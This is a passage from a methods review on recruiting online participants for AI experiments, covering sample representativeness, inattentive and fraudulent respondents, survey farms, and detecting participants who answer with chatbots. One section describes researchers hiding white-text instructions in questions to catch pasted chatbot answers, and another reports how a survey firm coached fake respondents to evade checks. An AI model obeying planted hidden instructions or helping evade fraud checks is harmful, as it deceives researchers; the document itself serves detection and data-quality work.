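Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tried to tell these apart using 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses. They split each sample by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race, which gave up to 16 groups per study, and estimated the effect in each group. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons between a group in the original sample and the same group on MTurk, but the two effects were never both significant and in opposite directions.

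They then compared groups of people within each study. If older people responded more strongly to a particular message, for example, they should have done so in both samples. But the groups with larger effects in the original sample mostly did not have larger effects on MTurk. Nearly all the groups were close to the study's overall average, and the remaining differences looked like noise. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the first explanation was the main one, and that the effects were similar because people responded similarly.

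### Limits of this evidence

These experiments could have missed a fair amount of variation between people. Coppock also tested for differences in individual effects, including differences unrelated to any measured trait, and found them in only a small minority of comparisons. In *Errata*, Coppock later corrected the reported power of that test, which is its chance of detecting real variation. With 500 people per group, the test had a 61 percent chance of detecting variation if individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.2, and a 15 percent chance if it was 0.1, both measured in standard deviations of the answers. The average effect in these experiments was only about 0.2. A message that moved half the participants by 0.4 and the other half not at all would produce that average with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the test could easily have missed the difference between the two halves.

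Samples also agree less when researchers have reason to expect people to respond differently to a treatment. Coppock cites a 2014 study by Krupnikov and Levine, who chose treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others. The correlation between their effects on MTurk and those in a sample from the polling company YouGov was 0.41.

Claims about subgroups are more likely to be wrong than claims about averages. In the welfare experiment, Stagnaro and colleagues found that the effect differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples. Weighting the other samples recovered the average effect but not these differences. A persuasion study on Prolific might therefore estimate the average effect correctly but wrongly conclude that a chatbot persuades Republicans and Democrats equally well.

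Coppock adds that weighting can't help when an unmeasured trait affects both who signs up and how they respond. In an AI study, curiosity about new technology could be such a trait.

The most important limitation for AI research is that nearly all of this evidence comes from short, fixed messages, with everyone in a treatment group reading the same thing. In a conversation with a chatbot, what participants read depends on what they type, and in an uplift trial the benefit depends on how well they use the tool, so results can vary much more from person to person. The replications are good grounds for expecting a short AI-written argument to have similar average effects in Prolific and national samples. They are weaker grounds for expecting the same of a long conversation, and they provide very little evidence on whether a chatbot helps crowdworkers with a difficult task as much as it would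 help other people.

### Traits that quotas often leave out

By the composition formula in the previous section, a trait distorts the average effect only if it is both unusually common or rare in the sample and related to how people respond. Four traits seem likely to meet both conditions in at least some AI studies: education, politics, experience of past studies and familiarity with AI. Douglas and colleagues' samples give an idea of how far suppliers differ on the first three when a researcher sets no quotas:

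| Supplier | Four-year degree or higher | Democrats and leaners | Republicans and leaners | Surveys in the past week (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 51% | 68% | 20% | 13.5 |
| MTurk through CloudResearch | 65% | 56% | 33% | 40 |
| MTurk | 82% | 65% | 31% | 15 |
| Qualtrics panels | 42% | 43% | 43% | 5 |

Somewhat more than a third of American adults have a four-year degree, so all four samples had too many graduates, and MTurk's had far too many, if its members reported their education truthfully. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, found the same bias in data from 2021. Between 46 and 62 percent of their participants had a degree, depending on the supplier, and Prolific had the highest share. They accepted only people who used a computer and passed simple checks, which may have raised the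 figures. Education could plausibly matter a lot in uplift trials, where participants have to understand and apply what the AI tells them.

Political interest is harder to measure and adjust for than party, which a researcher can simply ask about and then use for quotas or weights. The expensive probability panels also represented political interest less well than the opt-in samples did. In Mercer and Lau's comparison, all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights accounted for volunteering and voter registration. Two of the opt-in samples were within a point of the true figure, and the third was 3 points too high. People who agree to join a probability panel are apparently more civic-minded than average, so a persuasion experiment on one could understate the effect, as in the earlier example of a politically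 engaged panel.

The survey counts in the table are rough, because people remember them badly. MTurk members reported a median of 15 surveys in the past week but only 130 in the past year. Crowdworkers have still clearly taken far more studies than most people, and they may recognise a persuasion experiment within a minute and guess its purpose. Researchers make this more likely when they follow the common practice of admitting only people with a long record of approved work. Douglas and colleagues, for example, required at least 100 past surveys on the three crowdwork options. Samples can also skew towards experienced participants without such a rule. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 2,500 participants with Prolific's active members in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most demographic differences were modest, but members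 with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries. Replacing experienced participants has a drawback, since Stagnaro and colleagues found that professional respondents gave better answers.

There is much less data on AI familiarity. Crowdworkers are comfortable online, and AI developers pay some of them to rate chatbots, so they probably use AI more than the public does, but it is unclear by how much. Studies that measure AI use on these platforms often can't show the size of the difference. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) screened a British sample on Prolific, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, for people who used a chatbot at least weekly. The matching doesn't make the share of weekly users on Prolific a good estimate of the share in Britain. Signs of chatbot use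 during a survey, a different measure, vary greatly by supplier. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 percent of 49 on MTurk showed such signs in the same short survey.

An easy improvement would be to copy a question about AI use from a recent probability-panel survey and ask it before the treatment. The researchers could then see how much their sample's AI use differs from the panel's, weight by the answers, and report the effect separately for heavy users and non-users.

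### What "nationally representative" means on an order form

A researcher who orders a "nationally representative" opt-in sample usually gets a quota sample. In the surveys that Peyton (2020) ran on Lucid, the quotas covered age, gender, race or ethnicity, and region, each matched separately. Such a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of over-65s but too few women over 65. *Are we collaborative yet* (2026), a study of delays in online communication, balanced 300 Prolific participants on only sex and age and called the sample "somewhat representative".

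Suppliers don't always deliver the sample a researcher orders. Cohen and colleagues asked Qualtrics for 30 people in each of seven age brackets. They received 28 people aged 18 to 29 and 180 in their sixties, though Qualtrics didn't charge for the surplus. A supplier's participant pool can also change suddenly. In July 2021, a blogger with an audience of mostly young women recommended Prolific as a way to earn money, and the people who then joined skewed the pool. A study without a quota on sex could have recruited quite different participants in August than in June.

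On an exchange, other clients' orders can affect which participants are left. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, gives the example of software that sends beer drinkers to a survey about beer and gum chewers to a survey about gum, so that a political survey gets neither. An AI experiment could likewise lose many chatbot users if another client is paying for them that week, and the researcher would have no way of knowing. When Langer asked suppliers how they find their members, one replied that it recruits "by invitation", which turned out to include banner advertisements on social media.

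Langer points out that the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, advises against calling opt-in samples representative. Researchers who use these samples can instead report the supplier, the dates, the quotas and any minimum number of past studies required of participants, and show the unweighted make-up of the sample next to the population figures.

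## Inattentive and fraudulent respondents

People spoil a sample in different ways. Some sign up honestly and then stop reading. Some give false answers for fun. Others lie about who they are to get into a paid study, enter it several times, or work for a business that fills in surveys in bulk. A check that stops one group may miss the others, and every check turns away some honest people.

### Careless participants

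In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of online data is junk, depending on the platform. He worries more about careless people than about bots.

Attention checks are the usual defence, but many people fail them. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) reports on a September 2018 MTurk survey of 1,440 people that included two items telling them which answer to give. Among respondents with an ordinary American internet address, 41 percent failed at least one. Some of them probably weren't reading, but Sulik points out that attention lapses even when people watch Netflix, so one failure is weak evidence of how carefully someone answered the rest of a survey.

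Passing an attention check is also weak evidence that a respondent is attentive. Barends and de Vries analysed five MTurk datasets in *Noncompliant responding* and found that some respondents gave meaningful answers to the check items but not to the other questions. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* reports that failures are more common among young and less educated people, so dropping everyone who fails leaves an older, better educated sample.

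Researchers can also check whether a respondent's answers are consistent. Kennedy and colleagues asked for a year of birth at the start and an age at the end, which catches people who click at random but also anyone who mistypes. Minimum completion times catch people who rush, but also some fast readers. Unusual slowness can be a warning sign too. Respondents who were hiding their location averaged 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, probably because they were looking up the answers, while ordinary respondents averaged 30 seconds.

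A supplier's respondents can become less attentive within months. *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020* (Ternovski and Orr, 2022) found a significant rise in failed attention checks among 152,967 people surveyed through the Lucid exchange between January 2020 and June 2021. Those who failed gave less reliable demographic data and less stable answers, and there was some evidence that including them shrank measured effects. Ternovski and Orr suggest that researchers who found no effect in a Lucid study consider repeating it. This advice would also apply to an AI persuasion experiment on Lucid that found no effect.

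### Trolls and people who say yes to everything

Trolls answer falsely for amusement or to make a point, and they can pass an attention check because they read the questions. Trap questions, which ask about something almost nobody has done, catch some of them. These questions also catch people who say "yes" to everything in the hope of qualifying for more surveys, and researchers can't tell the two groups apart from the trap answers alone. Trap questions don't detect a troll who lies only about the topic of the study.

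Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov in which a fifth of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3 percent of under-30s agreed when Pew put the same question to its probability panel a month later. In an earlier opt-in survey, Pew asked respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those who gave their age as under 30 said they were. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24 percent claimed to have a license, compared with 2 percent of everyone else.

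Many of these people had probably misreported their age or ethnicity, as in Mercer and Lau's comparison of suppliers. Someone who says "yes" to everything will also say they are Hispanic. An AI study that uses an opt-in panel and reports separate results for young adults therefore risks describing people who only claim to be young.

### Participants who hide where they are

In the summer of 2018, researchers on MTurk began to receive nonsensical answers, and many blamed bots. Kennedy and colleagues checked the IP addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 of their own surveys, all of which had requested American respondents. At the peak in 2018, about 20 percent of respondents were abroad or were using a server that masks a computer's location. The share had already passed 15 percent in April 2015, more than three years before researchers raised the alarm.

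In one of these surveys, 96 of 576 respondents had a foreign or masked address. About a quarter of those with masked addresses failed at least one of five quality checks, compared with 3 percent of ordinary respondents. The survey included an experiment that asked people to judge characters in short stories, and differences between treatments were only 28 percent as large among the 96 as among the rest. The dilution formula predicts that the full sample's effects would then be 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.88 times their proper size, and Kennedy and colleagues measured 0.87.

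Attention checks would not have solved this problem. In the larger September survey, 27 percent of respondents had suspicious addresses, as did 17 percent of those who passed both attention checks.

Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, ran four studies over five years to find out who was behind such answers. They showed MTurk members with a record of bad data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant (a brinjal in Indian English). These members gave the Indian name 96 percent of the time. The team also invited people whose surveys looked automated to video interviews, and met people abroad who spoke little or no English and were trying to earn money. Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against this kind of fraud. But Kennedy and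 colleagues, who had no such product, also found almost no sign of bots. The interviews and picture tests ended in 2023, so we can learn little from them about the AI agents that can now complete surveys.

Each of these checks has drawbacks. An IP address lookup blocks Americans who are travelling or who mask their location for privacy. A picture test can fail an eligible Indian immigrant. A video interview is harder to fake, but it takes staff time and loses people who don't want to appear on camera. It also doesn't prove that the person on the call will be the one who takes part in the study.

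Researchers disagreed about whether MTurk was still usable with enough screening. Chmielewski and Kucker compared data from before, during and after summer 2018. Well-established findings failed to replicate, but screening reduced the damage. Kay (2025) later found that neither common attention checks nor recruiting only members with good reputations fixed the problem. CloudResearch went further and vetted members individually. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that the company assessed about 165,000 members and blocked about 65,000.

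### Repeat entrants and survey farms

One person with several accounts counts as several participants. Researchers can check for duplicate IP addresses, but people who live together often share one. For that reason, *Assessing Diabetes-Relevant Data Provided by Undergraduate and Crowdsourced Web-Based Survey Participants* allowed duplicates in an MTurk survey of people with diabetes. Nearly a third of the responses came from duplicate addresses, often seconds apart, which suggests that people were retrying the eligibility page rather than that family members were each responding. The survey took 25 minutes and paid $0.25, so low pay does not protect a study from repeat attempts.

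The check also misses people who change their address between attempts. Litman found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale, and a bought account comes with its own ID and history. Face scans and bank details make using a bought account harder, but the owner can pass the identity check and then hand the account over.

Survey farms do the same thing on a larger scale. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged eight people over two market research companies, Op4G and Slice, that had billed $10 million for fabricated data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, senior staff at Op4G decided in 2014 to increase revenue by paying people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as real respondents. The company coached the ants to get past its own clients' checks, telling them how to answer screening questions,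 how long to spend on each survey and how to hide their location. At least three of the defendants have since pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*.

Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes what happened to universities and hospitals that were clients of the survey firm Op4G. The firm often mixed real answers with fake ones, so clients can't tell which of their data to keep. In June 2026, a medical journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not prove that they had received fake data but no longer trusted their conclusions. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, discarded all the data from a survey on mindfulness and paid to collect it again. That study's main findings held up and the numbers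 changed only slightly, but he could not have known this without repeating the survey.

### A test of three screening methods

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing bad respondents from the same sample of 11,114 American adults, whom Pew recruited through Lucid in November 2024. The first was a set of four trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10 percent said yes). The second was CloudResearch's automated prescreening, which combines a few questions with device checks. The third was to ask for a name and address and keep only people who appeared in a national file of registered voters.

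| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

The last row is the fairest test because attentive people should give much the same answers whichever option comes first, and none of the methods tests for that directly. The middle row was bound to improve because trap questions remove people who say "yes" too often. Prescreening removed more than twice as many people as the trap questions for about the same gain, so it probably discarded many honest respondents.

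Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. About half the sample refused to give a name and address, and only 3 percent of those who refused said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Honest people were protecting their privacy, while many bad respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who was possibly someone else. Researchers who treat willingness to share personal details as a sign of honesty may therefore select for bad respondents.

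Cleaner data also didn't always give more accurate results. Before prescreening, the sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 presidential election, close to the real result. After prescreening, Harris led by 6 points. The honest respondents leaned towards Harris, but the bad ones had offset this because they tended to say they had voted for the winner.

### Why rare and well-paid groups attract fraud

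Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, paid a well-known research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. They asked who salutes first, a question former officers said any soldier could answer, and then asked about rank, postings and years of service. They judged 82 percent of respondents invalid. Over 43 percent failed the saluting question, and most of the others described careers that law or Army rules made impossible.

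Impostors can outnumber real experts even when few people lie, partly because experts are rare. Suppose that one panel member in 1,000 is a trained virologist and that 2 percent of the others would claim to be one for a well-paid study. About 20 impostors then apply for every virologist, so 95 percent of applicants are fake. A knowledge test that stops nine impostors in ten and passes every virologist still leaves two impostors for each virologist. If half the panel were eligible and 2 percent of the rest lied, impostors would make up only about 2 percent of applicants, even without a test.

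Pay raises the share of people willing to lie and the effort they put into it. Studies of rare groups also tend to pay more, and their recruitment takes longer, which gives people time to learn the right answers. In Bell and Gift's survey, the share of respondents who passed the saluting question but described impossible careers jumped from 15 to 66 percent partway through the first round, perhaps because the answer had spread. In that round, the survey ended as soon as someone failed. In the next round, people who failed continued for a while before the survey ended, and the failure rate doubled from 31 to 63 percent, plausibly because they could no longer tell which question had stopped them, though the supplier had also changed.

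Open links are even riskier. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites a survey of American beekeepers in which only 4 percent of 2,622 responses were legitimate. NORC recommends probability panels as the remedy, and runs one itself, but even a good panel may contain too few virologists for a trial.

Fraud in small demographic groups led to a prominent retraction in March 2026. The Bible Society, a British charity, had reported a "quiet revival" in churchgoing, based on a 2024 YouGov survey in which 12 percent of respondents said they attended church at least monthly, up from 8 percent in 2018. The rise was especially large among young people. YouGov said in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that it had found fraudulent respondents in the groups the survey emphasised, enough to shift the main result by a few points, compared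 with a total increase of four points. The survey had set quotas for young people by ethnicity, and YouGov explains that fraudsters target such groups because they have few genuine members and receive many survey invitations.

Mbakwe reports in *'Frustrating and disappointing'* that YouGov had failed to switch on some of its quality controls, including those for people abroad and repeat attempts. According to the Church Times, the Bible Society had repeatedly asked for reassurance about the data over 15 months but had no access to YouGov's fraud detection systems. A general assurance from a supplier is therefore less useful than a list of the checks it ran and how many people each one removed.

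### Screening before the treatment

Researchers can preregister their screening rules, which means publishing them with a date stamp before collecting data. This stops them from choosing, after seeing the results, the exclusions that give the answer they like. A reasonable procedure for an online AI experiment would be:

1. Advertise the study without naming the group it needs, and pay everyone for a short screening survey whether or not they qualify. This removes most of the reward for lying. NORC warns that withholding the topic can conflict with informed consent, so the IRB should approve the wording, and people should learn the topic before they agree to the main study.
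2. Ask people to turn off any software that masks their location, then check their address. Kennedy and colleagues blocked 85 of 406 people this way. They let in six whose addresses they couldn't look up and checked them later. All six turned out to be in small Midwestern towns, probably with slow connections. People should also have a way to appeal.
3. Mix a few trap questions, a neutral attention check and an open question in with ordinary ones. Don't end the survey at the item someone fails.
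4. Exclude people for two failures rather than one. If an honest person fails each of four independent checks 5 percent of the time, a one-failure rule removes 19 percent of honest people and a two-failure rule removes 1 percent. The cost is that a careless person who fails each check half the time is caught 69 percent of the time instead of 94.
5. Randomly assign only the people who pass, and publish how many failed each check and what they said about their age, education and ethnicity.

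Before assignment, the team should also check specialists' documents, hold a live video call with them and ask questions that take practical experience to answer. Novices are harder to verify because an experienced person can fail a knowledge test on purpose. Course records or a public employment history are better evidence of inexperience than a test.

Researchers can keep recording signs of carelessness after the treatment, but they should use them to describe the data rather than to exclude participants, because the treatment may have affected who responds carelessly.

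## Participants who answer with a chatbot's help

A real, eligible person can still paste a survey's questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 taxonomy in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, distinguishes three ways AI can affect a study. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study. In partial mediation, a person takes part but gets a chatbot's help with some answers. In spillover, people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved, whether or not it is. Rilla, Werner and colleagues had proposed the same three categories in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Their examples of spillover include people who trust a game partner less, or more, because they suspect it is a chatbot.

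Partial mediation, or AI-assisted answering, includes both people who have a chatbot invent an opinion for them and people who only want it to fix their English. Researchers usually see the same kind of polished paragraph from both. Estimates of how common AI-assisted answering is depend heavily on how researchers look for it.

### Text classifiers

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers $1 each in June 2023 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, a task that is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. They trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier version of the task, before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was 99 percent accurate on test summaries. Of 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46 percent) as more likely AI than human, and assigned 15 (33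 percent) at least a 98 percent probability of being AI. These results are the source of the often quoted range of 33 to 46 percent, which is rough because the sample was small.

A larger study on Prolific the next month produced a similar estimate. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave 168 people the same task without mentioning AI, and estimated that 33 to 35 percent used it.

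Few researchers can build such a classifier, because it requires human answers to the same task from before chatbots. General-purpose detectors do worse. GPTZero detected only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries in the MTurk study. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used language models to classify answers from seven surveys. The best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, flagged an average of 31 percent of answers in the three surveys that followed ChatGPT's release, but also 6 percent in four surveys from 2021. GPT-4 flagged 42 percent of the 2021 answers, nearly all of which must have been written by humans.

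Classifiers also struggle when a chatbot only edits a person's answer. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on answers from three old surveys and on AI versions of those answers. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 when a model had written the whole answer, but only 0.64 to 0.74 when the model had reworded a person's answer.

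### Keystroke and paste logs

A short script in the survey page can record each key press and paste. If a 300-character answer appears after four key presses, the participant didn't type it there. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used this method in three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. The script flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it.

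About 9 percent of participants submitted answers consistent with help from AI or from someone else, despite measures to discourage it. These participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have been using a stand-in. They also answered questionnaire scales less consistently. In simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank effects by 10 percent and raised the required sample by up to 30 percent. If cheaters don't respond to the treatment at all, the dilution formula gives a 9 percent smaller effect and a 21 percent larger required sample. Noisier answers could account for the rest.

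Paste logs miss people who read a chatbot's answer on their phone and type it out. Typing rhythm may reveal some of them. Mehta, Kumar and Singla (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, found that typing rhythm was a strong signal of AI-assisted plagiarism, while human judges and detectors given only the text did little better than chance.

Logs can also wrongly suggest that someone used a chatbot, such as when they draft in a word processor or copy an unfamiliar term to look it up. *A Penny for Your Prompts* therefore required more than one event before flagging a participant. It flagged people who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open question.

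People who cite Rilla and colleagues often overlook the difference between pasting and AI use. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*, for example, reports that nearly half of respondents copied and pasted answers, "strongly suggesting" that many were using chatbots. The figure comes from a pilot study on Prolific, in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on one page with an open question. This includes anyone who only copied the question. Rilla and colleagues present the pilot as an illustration rather than a new empirical finding, but their introduction encourages the misreading by referring to "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions".

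In Veselovsky and colleagues' data, pasting was more common than estimated AI use. On MTurk, 89 percent of summaries involved pasting, often from the abstract itself, while the estimated rate of AI use was 33 to 46 percent. On Prolific, 53 percent of workers copied and pasted, and the estimated rate of AI use was about a third. In Rilla and colleagues' main study, which blocked pasting and added other checks, 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste.

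Prolific now offers its own behavioural checks for free-text questions. Haycraft Mee (2026), in *Introducing authenticity checks*, reports that the company's tool wrongly flags 0.6 percent of authentic participants and that 98.7 percent of its flags are correct. The second figure depends on how common AI use is. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31 percent of the test answers must have been AI-assisted. If the tool catches 80 percent of AI-assisted answers, 93 percent of its flags would be correct in a study where 9 percent of answers are AI-assisted, but only 57 percent would be correct where 1 percent are. Under Prolific's guidance, researchers may use the checks to decide whom to exclude from an analysis, but not as sufficient grounds for refusing to pay.

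### Hidden instructions and trick questions

Researchers can also hide an instruction in a question by writing it in white text on a white background. Someone who copies the whole question into a chatbot copies the instruction too. In Rilla and colleagues' main study, 16 people (1.6 percent) gave answers containing "hazelnut", the word specified in the hidden instruction. This method misses people who upload a screenshot or delete "hazelnut" before submitting, and some models can recognise and ignore such instructions.

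Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises against hidden text because dark mode or assistive technology can reveal it to honest participants. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for hidden instructions, which were among the five best of 12 tests. When 211 people took the tests in person, fewer than 2 percent failed each of those five. But the researchers designed the tests to find AI agents, and warn that the tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

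Ordinary questions can also reveal chatbot text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked 199 people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. Suspected users also tended to call a red ball a "sphere", while most others called it "round" or "a circle". People can give these answers without a chatbot's help, so they are only a reason to check the logs.

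Fast completion is a less useful sign of chatbot use than many researchers assume. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI answers, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected chatbot users took longer than other participants, with a median of ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

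### Self-report

Researchers can also ask participants whether they use chatbots. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Of these, 34 percent said they had used a chatbot to help with open-ended survey questions. According to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), about a quarter of participants used one sometimes and fewer than 10 percent very frequently. The 34 percent includes anyone who has ever used one, so the share of AI-assisted answers in a typical study should be lower.

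Participants' most common reason for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts, and many also used it when instructions were unclear. AI use was more common among men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people new to Prolific, so excluding everyone who used it could make a sample less representative.

Many participants who use AI don't admit it. In a second Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 people left strong evidence of AI use, such as an impossibly fast summary or text pasted from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, none of the 150 Prolific participants said they had used AI, although the paste rules had flagged a few. On MTurk, 39 percent said they had, but some of them may have been clicking at random.

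The estimates for Prolific therefore range from a few percent to about a third. They don't show that AI use has fallen since 2023, because the highest estimate came from a tedious summarising task with no instructions about AI, and the 9 percent estimate came from studies that discouraged it. For a Prolific survey with a few open questions and a clear request not to use AI, about 10 percent seems a sensible planning figure.

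### Asking people not to use AI and making it harder

In their second study, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summary task. Each version combined one of three requests not to use AI (none, indirect or direct) with one of three task formats (abstract shown as an image, pasting disabled, or neither). The table gives the estimated share of people using AI in four of the nine versions, each with about 80 people.

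| Measure | No restrictions | Direct request | Direct request and image | Direct request and no pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 27.6% | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| Strong evidence (timing, pasted ChatGPT text) | 10.9% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-report | 15.8% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

Directly asking participants not to use AI, with no other measure, cut AI use by 13 percent according to the classifier, 35 percent according to the strong evidence and 81 percent according to self-report. Self-reports probably exaggerate the request's success because it also makes people less willing to admit using AI. Similarly, disabling pasting removed much of the strong evidence along with some of the AI use. The classifier is the fairest of the three measures here, and it shows that a request plus an obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40 percent. An indirect request, to summarise "in your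 own words", had almost no effect.

Prolific cites the fall from 10.9 to 7.1 percent in its guidance, and Haycraft Mee reports that reminders cut AI use by 61 percent in the company's internal tests. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a request and a pledge coincided with a fall from 8 percent to zero, but each group had only 50 people, so this could easily be due to chance.

These measures have drawbacks. The direct request lowered the share of essential keywords that people kept in summaries classified as human-written. When *A Penny for Your Prompts* disabled pasting on MTurk, an estimated 27.5 percent or more of participants still used AI. Another 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" when asked how companies should handle data, and 14 percent sent no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the script. Warnings can also increase spillover by making people wonder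 who else is using AI.

For most online studies, the best approach is probably to ask participants directly not to use a chatbot, explain why, keep the instructions short and clear, and log pasting. Researchers who block pasting can still record attempts, as Rilla and colleagues did. Prolific also recommends questions about specific personal experience. It is easier for participants to say what they were looking for when they last opened a social media app than to give a chatbot the background it would need to answer for them.

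### More uniform answers

Chatbot answers resemble each other more than human answers do. Veselovsky and colleagues scored how similar the summaries were to one another. Those that the classifier labelled AI averaged 45.6, and the rest averaged 27.1. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a typical suspected chatbot answer about drone data covered four themes and a typical human answer only one, yet the chatbot answers were more alike. A simple wish to have the data deleted was nearly three times as common in the human answers.

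Xu and her co-authors compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with text they generated using AI. The AI text was more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. This comparison shows what happens when a model writes the whole answer. Participants who ask it to tidy up a paragraph may keep more of their own view, but the model may well remove any rude language.

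### Consequences for experiments on AI

In a persuasion experiment, a participant can paste the chatbot's argument into a second chatbot and send back its reply. The transcript is then an exchange between two models, and the participant may have read neither side. Participants whose opinions don't change dilute the average effect, and any change in opinion may be due to the second chatbot. A researcher who studies the transcripts to find out which arguments people resist would partly be studying a language model's objections.

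The two groups may also use AI at different rates, because defending a view on taxation is harder than chatting about gardening. Researchers can ask an open question before random assignment, with the paste log running, and exclude people on that basis, because excluding them after the treatment isn't safe. Pasting during the conversation is still worth reporting for each group.

Chatbot use can also create a false effect in free-text outcomes if it is more common in one group. Suppose researchers test whether a conversation with an AI makes people less hostile towards political opponents by asking participants to describe those opponents and counting the hostile descriptions. The conversation has no effect, and 30 percent of people in both groups would write something hostile themselves. If 10 percent of the control group and 25 percent of the treatment group let a chatbot write the description,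 and the chatbot is never hostile, the measured rates are 27 and 22.5 percent, a false reduction of 4.5 percentage points. Equal chatbot use in both groups would not create a false effect, but it would shrink any real one.

AI-assisted answers also distort human baselines, which researchers use to judge whether a model matches or beats people. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, summaries labelled AI kept 40.1 percent of the essential keywords, while those labelled human kept 31.2 percent. If a third of the summaries in the human baseline came from AI, the baseline would rise to about 34.2 percent and the gap would shrink from 8.9 points to 5.9. The people flagged in the keystroke study likewise outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

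Crowdworkers who evaluate model outputs may also use AI. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience, and 58 had used crowdworkers for this kind of evaluation. If a worker asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, the chatbot's preference is recorded as a human one. A text classifier can't detect this because the worker submits no text, and a paste log records nothing unless the worker copies from the page. Where a result depends on unaided human judgement, researchers may need to record participants' screens or supervise them in person.

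## AI agents that complete whole surveys

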